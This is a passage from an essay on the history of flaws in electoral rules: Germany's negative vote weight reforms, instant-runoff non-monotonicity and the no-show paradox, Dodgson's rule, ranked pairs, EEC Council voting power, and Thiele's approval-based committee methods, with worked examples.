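|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 9.73 | 8.80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SPD bill | 7.23 | 5.76 | 791 | 612 |
| Coalition bill | 3.83 | 3.81 | 982 | 915 |

Knobloch's covering letter gave only the averages, which favoured the coalition. In the other columns, more than nine in ten simulated elections under the coalition's bill still had at least one case, a higher proportion than under the opposition SPD's bill.

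The SPD's bill kept the old division but enlarged the Bundestag until every party's total, including its overhang seats, fitted its share of the second votes. A party could still gain a seat by losing votes, but the analysts' example casts doubt on whether all such cases were equally serious. If the CDU had won 7,400 fewer votes in Thuringia in 2009, it would have had 195 seats instead of 194, but the Bundestag would have grown from 666 members to 671, so the CDU's share of the seats would have fallen slightly, from 29.13 to 29.06 per cent. In the Schleswig-Holstein example, by contrast, the party's share would have risen.

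The simulation also missed a flaw in the coalition's bill. The analysts varied a party's second votes while holding turnout fixed, as if its supporters had come to the polling station and left the second vote blank. But under this bill turnout decided how many seats each state received, so the result could be different if the same people stayed at home. The campaign group Mehr Demokratie (2011) tested this on Dresden, the city whose delayed vote had led to the reform. If 5,000 CDU voters there had stayed at home, Saxony would have lost a seat to Berlin, and the CDU would have won that seat. In this example of the no-show paradox, the party would have had 178 seats nationally instead of 177.

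Hesse (2013), in *Wahlrecht 2013 mit Schattenseiten*, found another case in the 2009 results. If 12,523 supporters of the Left party in Bavaria had not voted, the Left would have gained a seat. Hesse, who had written an expert opinion for the CDU/CSU group, did not count this as negative vote weight, because the court had mentioned only a change in second votes in its 2008 definition. That may be the right reading of the ruling, but the distinction hardly matters to a Left voter in Bavaria.

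The Bundestag passed the bill on 29 September 2011, three months after the deadline, with only the coalition's votes. The final version gave the extra seats first to lists with overhang seats, which would have prevented the Schleswig-Holstein example. The simulation's figure of 3.8 therefore applies to the earlier version of the bill, not to the law. But the law still divided seats among the states by turnout, so voters could do better by staying at home.

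The coalition had a motive to preserve overhang seats, since the CDU and CSU had won all 24 of them in 2009. But the alternatives also had drawbacks. Pappi and Herrmann calculate that under Pukelsheim's method, the CDU's 80,565 voters in Bremen would have had no CDU member from their state in 2009, because the party would have had to give up list seats there to offset the constituencies it won elsewhere.

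This time, critics objected before the vote. Meyer (2011), in *Zusammenfassung der Stellungnahme zu den Wahlrechtsreform-Entwürfen*, told the Bundestag that the bill was unconstitutional, chiefly because it was meant to keep as many overhang seats as possible. Meyer then challenged the new law in court on behalf of 214 members of parliament from the SPD and the Greens. Fehndrich and Zicht, together with more than 3,000 other people, filed a separate complaint in December 2011 (Rossi 2011, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*).

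The court struck the law down on 25 July 2012, before Germany had held an election under it. According to Behnke, the judges objected that negative vote weight could still occur in a modified form and that the law allowed too many overhang seats without compensating the other parties.

### A larger Bundestag, then a smaller one

In February 2013 every group in the Bundestag except the Left agreed on a replacement. It divided seats among the states by population, which does not depend on turnout, and then among the parties within each state. The result set a minimum number of seats for each party. The Bundestag then grew until every party had at least its minimum and the totals matched the parties' shares of the second votes.

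If the 2013 law counts as the repair, the action lag was 19 years from Meyer's article. The Dresden vote made the effect widely known eleven years after the article, and the court acted nearly three years after that. Behnke is not sure the law does count as the repair. Under it, as under the SPD's earlier bill, a change in one party's votes could alter the size of the whole Bundestag, so whether the flaw was gone depended on how it was defined.

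The law's more visible drawback was the size of the Bundestag, which reached 736 members in 2021. In 2023 parliament fixed the number at 630 and abolished overhang seats. A candidate who comes first in a constituency now enters the Bundestag only if the party's second votes in that state entitle it to the seat. A party can therefore no longer lose a list seat in one state and keep the member anyway, so the old mechanism cannot work. But some constituencies now have no member of their own, even though a candidate came first there. Germany first used these rules in the February 2025 election.

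## How long did flaws in ranked voting rules go unnoticed?

A German party could lose a seat by winning votes. Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose an election in the same way, and the first known description of this failure came more than a century after the rule's invention. An election with 17 voters shows it, along with two other failures:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
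|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

B beats both A and C by 11 votes to 6, so B is the Condorcet winner. But B has the fewest first choices and drops out. B's five ballots pass to C, who beats A by 11 to 6.

Now suppose that two of A's six supporters behave differently:

| | First choices for A, B, C | Drops out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 vote as above | 6, 5, 6 | B | C beats A, 11 to 6 |
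| The two stay at home | 4, 5, 6 | A | B beats C, 9 to 6 |
| The two move C to first place | 4, 5, 8 | A | B beats C, 9 to 8 |

If the two voters stay home, B wins instead of C. They prefer B to C, so voting hurts them. This is the no-show paradox. If they instead vote but move C to the top of their ballots, C loses despite having more support, which is a failure of monotonicity.

Both changes work because C can beat A in the final round but would lose to B, so C wins only if A stays ahead of B in the first count. Taking two votes from A puts B in the final round instead, even if C receives those votes. A well-informed campaign could exploit this. In the bottom row, C has eight first choices and is losing to B. If two of those eight voters put A first instead, B drops out and C wins. *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections* describes the same manoeuvre, in which a candidate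 diverts some of her support to a second candidate to eliminate a third, whose votes will then transfer to her.

### Where to start counting

Hare's 1857 scheme for the single transferable vote lacked the feature that causes the trouble. According to Hoag and Hallett's *Proportional Representation* (1926), neither Hare nor Andræ at first transferred the ballots of losing candidates. Hare adopted the rule of eliminating the lowest candidate, one after another, in 1865. Thomas Wright Hill, an English schoolmaster, had come close to this rule decades earlier. When a Birmingham society used his plan in 1821, members got back any votes that had failed to elect anyone and could name somebody else. But they chose afresh each time, and no formula decided who dropped out.

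Both failures depend on the order of elimination, so 1865 is a better starting date than 1857. The single-seat version may date from slightly later. Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, credited it to W. R. Ware of Harvard and cited Hare's book as the source. The last edition that Hoag and Hallett list appeared in 1873, so Ware had probably proposed it by then.

Ware was not the first to think of the method. Nanson noted that Condorcet, who died in 1794, had mentioned it, "but only to be condemned". Condorcet presumably objected that the method can reject a Condorcet winner. If so, he noticed that flaw about seventy years before Hare adopted the elimination rule.

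### What Nanson saw and what he missed

Nanson read his paper, *Methods of election*, on 12 October 1882. In the section on Ware's method (misprinted as *Wake's Method* in the online edition), he states the objection in general terms. If a majority prefers each candidate on a long list to everyone further down, plurality voting can elect the last candidate. Ware's method can't elect that candidate, who would lose any final round, but it can eliminate everyone above the bottom two and so elect the second-worst.

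In *Methods of the Second Class*, an earlier section of the paper, Nanson gives an example with 12 voters. He uses it against the French system, which holds a second round between the top two candidates, but with three candidates the two methods give the same result. His totals imply these ballots:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
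| 3 | C | B | A |

C beats A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4, but C drops out first and B wins. Nanson used the example to show that the best candidate can lose. The same ballots contain the no-show paradox. If three of A's supporters stay at home, A has two first choices, C has three and B has four. A drops out, and C beats B by 5 to 4. The three absentees prefer C to B, so they have gained by not voting. Nanson wrote down this example in 1882, a century before anyone is known to have described the paradox. He was asking who should win, so he had no reason to check what would happen if some voters stayed at home.

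Nanson came even closer to noticing the failure of monotonicity. In *Other Methods of the Second Class*, he discusses procedures in which voters return to the polls after each elimination. He warns that "an astute elector" may vote for an inferior candidate in the first round to get rid of a strong rival to his favourite. C's supporters could use this trick in the 17-voter election. But Nanson doesn't repeat the warning in his section on Ware's method. He praises the method because nobody can help a favourite by ranking a strong rival last. This is correct, since a ballot's lower rankings count only after the favourite has been eliminated, but voters can sometimes help a favourite by ranking a weak candidate first.

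Perhaps Nanson thought that a single ballot paper removed the danger, because a voter who puts a weak candidate first can't switch back for the final round. In the 17-voter election, C's supporters don't need to switch back, because C wins the final round by 11 to 6 even though two of their votes count for A in that round.

### 1973, 1977 and 1983

The next known advance came 91 years later, in a 1973 *Econometrica* paper by J. H. Smith about how the results of voting rules change as the electorate changes. Smith proved that monotonicity can fail under a whole class of rules that give candidates points, eliminate some of them and then count again. In 1977 Gideon Doron and Richard Kronick pointed out that the single transferable vote belongs to this class. They gave a simple example and called the system "perverse" in their title.

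The no-show paradox went unnoticed for another six years. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) credits Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams as the first to consider participation as an axiom, in 1983, and the first to see that the single transferable vote violates it. According to a review of *On the practical possibility of a 'no show paradox'* (1986), their demonstration covered single-seat elections. In the 17-voter election, the two failures differ only in whether two people promote C or stay at home, but Fishburn and Brams's paper came ten years after Smith's proof.

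Counting from 1865, failures of monotonicity went unnoticed for at most 108 years and failures of participation for at most 118. The true figures could be lower, because supporters of proportional representation produced a large literature between 1865 and 1973, much of it in pamphlets and society journals, which may contain earlier mentions of these failures.

The system's opponents had more reason than its supporters to publicise any fault they knew of. Hoag and Hallett report the objections of two American reformers of the 1860s and 1870s. Senator Charles Buckalew, who promoted a rival system, thought Hare's was too complicated. Salem Dutcher conceded that it "insures a just representation" but expected it to cause dissatisfaction and fraud in practice. Neither objection is about votes that backfire. Andræ, an accomplished mathematician, might have been well placed to find the problem,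 but he considered the whole matter too simple to deserve attention. In 1871 he wrote to his son that the "big noise" about it was ridiculous.

### Were the flaws known and tolerated?

Of these flaws, the failure to elect a Condorcet winner was a drawback that people knew about and accepted. Nanson carefully explained the defect, then called Ware's method "extremely suitable for political elections". It was simple, it greatly improved on plurality voting, and in a contest between parties the strongest party would win however many candidates it ran. The Senate of the University of Melbourne had recently adopted it.

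The reply is much weaker for the other two failures. Nanson wrote of "the objection to this method", in the singular, and he meant the one about the Condorcet winner. His own method eliminates candidates with low Borda scores and never rejects a Condorcet winner, but it too lacks monotonicity, a defect he apparently did not know about.

Tasmania began using the single transferable vote for important public elections in 1896, and Hoag and Hallett reported in 1926 that Britain and all its larger self-governing dominions used it somewhere. If nobody had yet described the two failures, none of these places could have knowingly accepted them when they adopted the rule.

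Both failures have certainly been tolerated since 1983. Woodall (1995), in *Monotonicity*, used a story about a recount to explain the problem to readers of *Voting matters*, a journal about the single transferable vote. Candidate *a* has won, but just before the announcement somebody finds two ballots in the wrong pile that rank *a* first, not *b*. Correcting the mistake makes *a* lose. Tideman (1995), in *The Single Transferable Vote*, noted that the system was still used to elect the lower house in Ireland, the Senate in Australia and the House of Representatives in Malta. The action lag for both failures has therefore not ended.

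In *The Australian Vote*, Morton (2025) defends this choice. He accepts that instant runoff fails more of the theorists' tests than some of its rivals, but points out that nobody uses those rivals in real elections. Unlike the Borda count, instant runoff always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. It also lets a small party build support over several elections without spoiling the chances of a larger one. In Morton's view, the system combines several criteria, such as first choices and head-to-head strength, and deliberately puts none of them above the rest.

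This is a good answer to the complaint that B should have won the 17-voter election, since B was the first choice of only five people, which a reasonable person might count against B. It answers the other two complaints less convincingly, because someone who gives weight to first choices still has no reason to take the victory away from C for gaining two of them. The better defence is that such cases seem to be uncommon in practice and that the alternatives also have faults. For instance, Moulin's theorem shows that rules which always elect the Condorcet winner have the no-show paradox too.

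### The rule that Dodgson did not propose

Flaws in "Dodgson's rule" also appear to have gone unnoticed for a century. Dodgson taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote three pamphlets on voting between 1873 and 1876 for colleagues who had to choose among candidates for academic posts. The rule now named after him elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it elects the candidate who would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on individual ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

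In 2009 Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule*, collected four serious failures of this rule. One of them is a failure of monotonicity, in an example with 43 voters that Fishburn devised:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 | C, A, D, B |
| 9 | B, D, C, A |
| 9 | A, B, D, C |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 5 | B, A, C, D |

A loses only to C, by 24 to 19. A majority is 22, so A needs to overtake C on three ballots, which takes three swaps. C loses only to B, by 23 to 20, and needs to overtake B on just two ballots. But wherever B is above C, another candidate stands between them, so C needs two swaps on each ballot, or four in total. A wins with three. If the five voters in the bottom row move A up to first place, A no longer stands between B and C on those ballots. C can then overtake B on two of them with only two swaps, so C wins.

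The other failures also come from counting swaps. In Brandt's example of the first, A wins among 12 voters because it needs three swaps, while D needs at least four. If two more people copy each voter's ballot, A needs seven swaps and D only six, so D wins. D is tied with two of its rivals, and breaking each tie takes one swap whether there are 12 voters or 36. In another example, which Brandt takes from Hannu Nurmi, 14 voters rank D first and 15 rank D last, so D loses to each of the other three candidates by one vote. Moving D from last to first on one ballot takes three swaps and reverses all three defeats, so D wins.

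The last failure involves clones. In a 12-voter example, A wins because it needs only two swaps to overtake C on two ballots, whereas B needs three. When a copy of C joins the race, A has to overtake both copies on each of those two ballots, which takes four swaps, so B wins.

Fishburn published most of these criticisms in 1977, in a comparison of rules that elect the Condorcet winner. He called Dodgson's rule the least attractive of those he compared. Measured from 1876, the detection lag would be 101 years.

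But Dodgson never proposed the rule named after him. *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* (Green-Armytage, 2023) reports that Dodgson's 1876 pamphlet called for further debate if the majorities formed a cycle. The chairman would tell the meeting how many votes would have to change for each option to beat the rest, and members could then alter their ballots. If the cycle persisted, "there shall be no election". Because the count only informed the debate, the flaws in the later rule could not have decided an election under Dodgson's procedure.

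Green-Armytage traces the automatic version of Dodgson's count to a 1973 work by Fishburn. If that is right, the flaws went unnoticed for only four years, and Fishburn found them in a rule he had created himself. In 1977 he conceded that it "may be a bit unfair" to attach Dodgson's name to the rule.

Dodgson could probably have found the flaws. In *A discussion of the various methods of elections*, he tests other procedures by inventing ballots that make them go wrong. In one example, 11 people vote on whether to accept candidate *a*. Five rank *a* first and the other six rank *a* second, yet *a* fails to get a majority and is eliminated immediately. Nine of the 11 would have preferred *a* to whoever wins instead. Fishburn used the same technique on the automatic rule a century later.

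Publishing the flaws did not make them widely known. After a 1997 result on how hard it is to compute the winner, Dodgson's rule became one of the most studied rules in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that deals with voting. More than thirty years after Fishburn described the rule's shortcomings, that literature still often neglected them, which is why Brandt wrote his note. He also found that an example Tideman published in 2006 to show that the outcome can depend on the size of the electorate does not show this.

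### A gap that closed within two years

Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs much later, in 1987. The rule goes through the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted results rank the candidates, and the top one wins. Tideman designed the rule to be independent of clones, and it also passes the other three tests that Dodgson's rule fails.

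The gap was in what happens when two majorities are the same size. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, and that a lottery decides the order in which the rule considers these results. The rule rejects whichever result comes last, so each candidate has one chance in three of winning. Adding a clone of C that loses heavily to C raises B's chance to one in two, because the lottery must now order five equal results instead of three.

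In 1989 T. M. Zavist and Tideman repaired the rule by using ballots drawn at random to settle such ties. Clones are next to each other on every ballot, so this treats them alike. The flaw went undetected for two years at most, and Tideman may have known about it from the start. His 1987 paper had stated exactly what the rule was supposed to achieve, so readers had a definite claim to check.

### Dates of discovery

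A question mark in this table means that the true date may be earlier.

| Rule | Flaw | Proposed | First known notice | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Can reject the Condorcet winner | 1865 | By 1794 | Condorcet, who considered the method before anyone proposed using it |
| Instant runoff | Lacks monotonicity | 1865 | 1973? | Smith, by a proof about a whole class of rules; Doron and Kronick applied it to the single transferable vote in 1977 |
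| Instant runoff | No-show paradox | 1865 | 1983? | Fishburn and Brams, by testing a new axiom |
| Dodgson's rule | Winner can change if every ballot is copied equally often | 1876 or 1973 | 1977 | Fishburn, by a counterexample |
| Dodgson's rule | Lacks monotonicity | 1876 or 1973 | 1977 | Fishburn, by comparing rules against axioms |
| Dodgson's rule | Can elect a candidate who loses to every other | 1876 or 1973 | 2004? | Nurmi, by a counterexample; Fishburn had reported a more general failure in 1977 |
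| Dodgson's rule | Clones can change the winner | 1876 or 1973 | 2009? | Brandt, by a counterexample |
| Ranked pairs | No-show paradox | 1987 | 1988 | Moulin, by a proof about every rule that elects the Condorcet winner |
| Ranked pairs | Clones can matter when majorities are equal | 1987 | 1989? | Zavist and Tideman, who also repaired it |

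## Why do such flaws stay hidden?

Instant runoff can make a candidate lose by gaining votes, and an example with 17 ballots is enough to prove it. Yet the first known proof came 108 years after Hare adopted the rule. Delays like this have at least seven possible explanations, each of which fits some of the known cases but has limits.

### Some flaws appear only in a comparison

A single count cannot show that a candidate would have won with fewer votes, or that a state would have had more seats in a smaller House. Someone has to calculate a second result, and officials normally need only one. Seaton found the Alabama paradox because Congress wanted 76 apportionments of the same populations, and the delayed vote in Dresden gave people a reason to calculate how different vote totals would affect the result.

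When people do make the comparison, a flaw can show up immediately. When Dodgson's Oxford college, Christ Church, was electing new fellows in December 1873, he recommended a points system, unaware that Borda had proposed it a century earlier. One candidate, Becker, got 48 points and another, Baynes, got 47, but Baynes won a direct vote between the two and the college elected him (McLean, *Voting*, 2019). Without that second vote, Becker's one-point win would have looked like an ordinary close result. Dodgson withdrew his support for the points system in his next pamphlet, in 1874.

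The second election can be imaginary, however. Tideman was only 12 when he worked out what nominating Charlotte would do to Michelle's vote.

### The ballots that trigger a flaw may be rare or numerous

The German flaw stayed hidden for so long partly because elections seldom produced many overhang seats before 1990. Examples of a flaw can also be too large to find easily. Mathematicians refuted Thomas Schwartz's 1990 conjecture about one voting rule before anyone could write down an election that violated it.

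Neither obstacle explains why the no-show paradox in instant runoff went undetected. The example Nanson published in 1882, with 12 voters and three candidates, already contains it. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and 12 voters can divide among those rankings in 6,188 ways. A patient person could have checked them all, but only after someone had explained what to look for.

### Nobody has stated the property that fails

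Nanson missed the no-show paradox in his own example because he was not looking for it. Fishburn and Brams, who named it, are the first people known to have described it, in 1983.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that whether A ranks above B depends only on how voters rank those two, took even longer to get a name. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, credits Condorcet with noticing in 1788 that the Borda count lacks it. In Condorcet's example, 81 voters rank three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter is the Condorcet winner, but Paul wins on points.

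A candidate's Borda score is the sum of that candidate's votes in every head-to-head contest, which makes the cause easy to see:

| | Votes against the other | Votes against Jack | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 41 | 60 | 101 |
| Paul | 40 | 69 | 109 |

Paul wins only because he does better than Peter against Jack, who loses heavily to both. Condorcet complained that the method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgement".

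Condorcet did not turn this complaint into a general condition. Edward Huntington, the mathematician who had championed Hill's apportionment method, did so in 1938. He called it the "principle of relevance", according to Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory*. Arrow made a similar condition part of his impossibility theorem. When he saw a translation of Condorcet's passage in 1990, he was surprised that someone had anticipated him by almost two centuries.

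Condorcet's complaint also counts against this explanation, since he noticed the flaw without the axiom. But an axiom lets people test every other rule for the same flaw. An objection to one rule on one set of ballots is easier to overlook.

### A vote can look like power

Under the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

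Luxembourg's vote could never decide anything. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so their combined total for a proposal was always even. If that total was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If it was 10 or less, Luxembourg could raise it to 11 at most, and the proposal failed.

For weighted votes on matters that did not require a Commission proposal, the treaty added a second condition: at least four governments had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth government, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. For any one member, the other five can vote yes or no in 32 combinations. That member's vote decides the result in this many of them:

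| Member | Votes | On a Commission proposal | With the four-government condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France or Italy | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Belgium or the Netherlands | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The earliest known discussion of Luxembourg's position is by Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*. They found that Luxembourg gained power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community, even though its share of the votes fell. The flaw may have been noticed slightly earlier, since Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) list a 1975 work by Brams among the studies of voting power in the Council. It was therefore detected 18 or 19 years after the treaty. The Council had stopped using these weights at the end of 1972, before anyone recorded the flaw.

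The mathematics was available much earlier, and some people had already learned not to equate votes with power. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern pointed out that a member of a voting body may be unable to affect any outcome. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published an article called *Weighted voting doesn't work*.

The Council's weights seldom mattered in practice. The treaty postponed majority voting until 1 January 1966, as Deschamps notes in *More than ‘honest brokers’?*, and CVCE (2006) says that many decisions required unanimity until then. Luxembourg could therefore veto those decisions. France boycotted the Council from June 1965 to January 1966 because it feared that majority voting would threaten the common agricultural policy. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, proposed the compromise that ended the boycott. Under it, if a decision threatened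 a government's vital interests, talks would continue until everyone could accept the result, which gave each member an informal veto.

Luxembourg's negotiators may also have understood the arithmetic and accepted it. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) considers the case where Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. On a Commission proposal, Luxembourg would have decided the result whenever the other two disagreed and exactly two of the three large members were in favour. This happens in six of the 32 ways the other five members could vote, as many as for Belgium or the Netherlands. The close partnership among the three countries makes this plausible, but it is not evidence of what the negotiators were thinking.

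Most later writers simply repeated that Luxembourg had no power. They left out the four-government condition, which Brams and Affuso had described.

### Discoveries get lost

Whole voting rules have been forgotten for centuries. In the 1280s Ramon Llull, a Catalan mathematician and missionary, proposed that religious communities choose their leaders by comparing every pair of candidates and electing whoever won the most comparisons. In 1434 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed electing the Holy Roman Emperor by what is now called the Borda count. As McLean, Lorrey and Colomer point out in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, both rules are named after later inventors. Llull's is now called the Copeland rule, after a 1951 paper.

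Cusanus had read Llull. The only known copy of one of Llull's texts, from 1299, is apparently in Cusanus's handwriting, and McLean considers that text the weakest of the three that survive. In it, candidates meet one after another and each loser drops out, so not every pair is compared. This procedure would never reveal a majority cycle, because the last contest always leaves somebody undefeated. McLean and a colleague brought two of the texts back to scholars' attention in 1990. Friedrich Pukelsheim, who also devised a remedy for Germany's negative vote weight, and Günter Hägele published the earliest only in 2001, from a manuscript in the Vatican Library.

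Condorcet's 1785 book never disappeared, but few people understood it. It was mainly about juries. It showed that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is very likely to be right, and this result drew attention away from the passages on cycles. Jefferson sent a copy to James Madison, who kept it for nine days and passed it on. McLean finds no convincing evidence that any framer of the US Constitution understood the part about voting. Isaac Todhunter discussed the book in his 1865 history of probability, but complained that some of its propositions were "not consistent with each other", although that inconsistency was what Condorcet had discovered.

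Dodgson apparently knew none of this work when he began. The library opposite his rooms at Christ Church owned the volume containing Borda's paper and Condorcet's comments on it, but its pages were still uncut, so nobody could have read them. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, discovered this in the late 1940s. Scholars had also neglected Dodgson's own pamphlets until Black revived interest in all three men with *The Theory of Committees and Elections* in 1958. Nobody had a plausible account of how Condorcet meant to break a cycle until Young, the historian of apportionment methods, supplied one in 1988.

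Lost knowledge explains why people had to find the same flaws more than once, but not why the no-show paradox took so long to find, since there is no sign that anybody had found it earlier. Someone who is already looking can also rediscover a flaw without knowing of the earlier work, as Dodgson did with both the Borda count's failure and the majority cycle between 1873 and 1876.

### The people who gain have no reason to look

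According to McLean, Australian politicians adopted instant runoff and the single transferable vote mostly because they expected their own parties to benefit, and Nanson's mathematical arguments had little influence. A party that chooses a rule for this reason will probably judge it by how many seats the party wins, and question the rule only after losing some. Congress likewise put up with Hamilton's method as long as it could find a House size at which no state lost a seat.

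Rivals, by contrast, have a motive to expose flaws. When Borda presented his method in 1770, the minutes of the Academy of Sciences recorded no discussion. Condorcet, who became the Academy's secretary, despised Borda and wrote in 1775 that nobody had ever spoken of some of Borda's papers "or ever will". But his hostility also made him the Borda count's most searching early critic. He had the paper on voting printed in 1784 so that he could attack its method in his own book a year later.

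A flaw is less likely to attract a critic if its victims keep changing. Jefferson's method underrepresented small states at census after census, so New England knew it had a grievance. Instant runoff's failure of monotonicity can hurt one party this year and another the next, and neither will know unless somebody recounts the ballots under different assumptions. But even a permanent disadvantage does not guarantee an objection, since Luxembourg's government signed the treaty that gave it one.

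### A rule moves to a new setting

The Alabama paradox could do no harm while the House stayed the same size, as it was meant to under the 1850 law. It became a flaw when Congress began enlarging the House again but kept Hamilton's method.

Dodgson came across something similar at a lawn tennis tournament in Oxford, where a player who had lost early complained that the second prize had gone to somebody much worse. If the better player always wins, a knockout tournament finds the best player, but organisers were using the same draw to award the other prizes. Suppose 32 players are numbered in order of ability, and the first round pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. All the even numbers lose in the first round, and number 1 meets number 17 in the final, so the 17th-best player takes second prize. Even if the draw is random, the second-best player has a 15 in 31 chance of being in the same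 half as the best and missing the final.

Cederborg and Chi describe a similar problem in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a procedure for weighing ethical theories, and they say it became dangerous when a proposal for AI applied it to people.

Reusing a rule in a new setting cannot explain flaws that the rule already had in its original one. For example, Hare designed the single transferable vote for parliamentary elections, and it can fail monotonicity in those elections.

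### Flaws that surfaced quickly

In February 1793 France's National Convention received a proposal for a new election method designed by Condorcet. Geneva adopted the method, and in 1794 the Genevan mathematician Simon Lhuilier wrote a critique of it that the city's Legislative Committee ordered printed. He had detected the method's flaws less than two years after it was proposed.

Lhuilier was criticising a Geneva procedure that must have differed from the Condorcet method, although the two are easy to confuse. Figueira (2010), in *A Brief History of Social Choice*, lists his objections as applying to "the Condorcet method": it chooses an arbitrary winner when there is a cycle, and voters can manipulate it. But McLean reports another objection, that Geneva's method sometimes failed to elect a Condorcet winner. The method must therefore have been meant to find Condorcet winners but sometimes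 missed them, which cannot happen under a rule that elects whoever wins every head-to-head contest.

Lhuilier gave a counterexample. According to Figueira, he also worked out which combinations of preferences could have produced a given result, then compared their probabilities, assuming all rankings were equally likely.

Voters exposed a weakness of the Borda count at the Institut de France, which replaced the Academy after the Revolution. The Institut adopted the rule for electing members in 1796 and dropped it in 1800, after Napoleon intervened. By then members had learned to rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last. Borda protested that his method was "only for honest men". On the 17 ballots that give A 19 points, B 18 and C 14, two voters rank the candidates B, A, C. If both rank C above A instead, A falls to 17 points, C rises to 16, and B wins.

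This trick is easy to discover, because a voter only has to guess who the strongest rival is. Exploiting instant runoff's failure of monotonicity is harder, because a campaign has to know who will drop out first and where those votes will go. The electors at the Institut and Christ Church were also few enough to know roughly what one another preferred, so a surprising result would have stood out.

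Finding a flaw quickly did not always lead to a better rule. The Institut replaced the Borda count with a rule devised by a commission that included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Pierre Daunou, a later officer of the Institut, showed that this rule was defective too. Lhuilier's critique had little lasting influence, and a French journal reprinted it only in 1976.

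## What does testing rules against axioms find, and what does it miss?

Once someone has stated a complaint like Condorcet's as a precise axiom, testing a rule means looking for a profile on which the rule violates the axiom. One such profile proves that the rule fails. Showing that the rule satisfies the axiom takes a proof that covers every profile, because the rule might fail on one that nobody has tried.

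### Thiele's two rules

In an approval-based committee election, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and a rule uses those approvals to fill a fixed number of seats. Electing the candidates with the most approvals can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51 per cent of voters approve the same ten candidates for ten seats, the other 49 per cent may get nobody.

In 1895 the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a remedy, now called proportional approval voting. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first approved candidate on the committee, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins. A candidate adds fewer points when their supporters already have several approved candidates on the committee, which helps groups that have none.

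Finding the best committee can take a lot of work, since there are about 30 million ways to choose ten people from thirty. Thiele therefore offered a sequential version too, which fills one seat at a time. A ballot counts as a full vote until it has helped elect one person, then as half a vote until it has helped elect a second, then as a third of a vote. Sweden used a version of Thiele's method from 1909 to 1922 (Janson, 2016, *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods*).

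*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014; final version 2017) introduced the axiom that separates the two forms. If *n* voters fill *k* seats, a group of *n*/*k* voters is large enough to deserve one seat. Justified representation requires that whenever all members of a group at least that large approve the same candidate, at least one of those members approves someone on the committee.

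The optimising form always passes. Suppose that 1,000 voters elect ten members, and that 100 of those voters all approve Kim but approve none of the elected members. Adding Kim would add 100 points. A voter who approves four of the elected members loses a quarter of a point if any one of them is removed, so the four possible losses add up to one point. The same is true for a voter with any other number of approved members. The possible losses for the remaining 900 voters therefore total at most 900 points, spread over ten members, so there is at least one member whose removal loses no more than 90 points. Replacing that member with Kim raises the total, so the original committee cannot have had the highest score. The argument works for any number of voters and seats.

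The sequential form fails. Aziz and colleagues show this with 1,199 voters and ten seats, so that 119.9 voters deserve a seat:

| Voters who approve two candidates | Number | Voters who approve one candidate | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; A and C | 81 each | B; C | 80 each |
| D and E; D and F | 81 each | E; F | 80 each |
| G and H; G and I; G and J | 49 each | H; I; J | 96 each |
| | | K | 120 |

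A and D have 162 approvals each and take the first two seats. The ballots they share with B, C, E and F now count half, so each of those four drops from 161 to 120.5. G takes the third seat with 147, which cuts H, I and J from 145 to 120.5. B, C, E, F, H, I and J take the seven remaining seats, and K, with 120, gets none. K's 120 supporters have no representative, although 119.9 voters were enough to deserve one.

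The mistake was electing G. Once H, I and J are on the committee, every supporter of G has another representative. Replacing G with K would subtract half a point for each of those 147 voters, or 73.5 in total, and add 120. The optimising form elects K instead of G, but the sequential form cannot remove a member it has already elected.

If nobody noticed this flaw earlier, it went undetected for about 120 years. Apart from the lack of an axiom, it was hard to see because it occurs only with at least six seats, according to later work that Aziz and colleagues cite, and only when voters' choices overlap. Janson shows that if each voter simply approves one party's list, Thiele's methods give the same result as Jefferson's, which never gives a party less than its quota rounded down.

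Changing the fractions does not help. Aziz and colleagues prove that if a ballot keeps any fixed weight after electing one person, the sequential form fails justified representation on large enough committees. If the ballot keeps no weight, the rule satisfies justified representation but can treat a large group badly. Suppose 98 voters approve A and B, one approves only C, and one approves only D. With three seats to fill, the rule elects A or B, then gives the 98 ballots no further weight and elects C and D. This committee satisfies justified representation because every voter has a representative.

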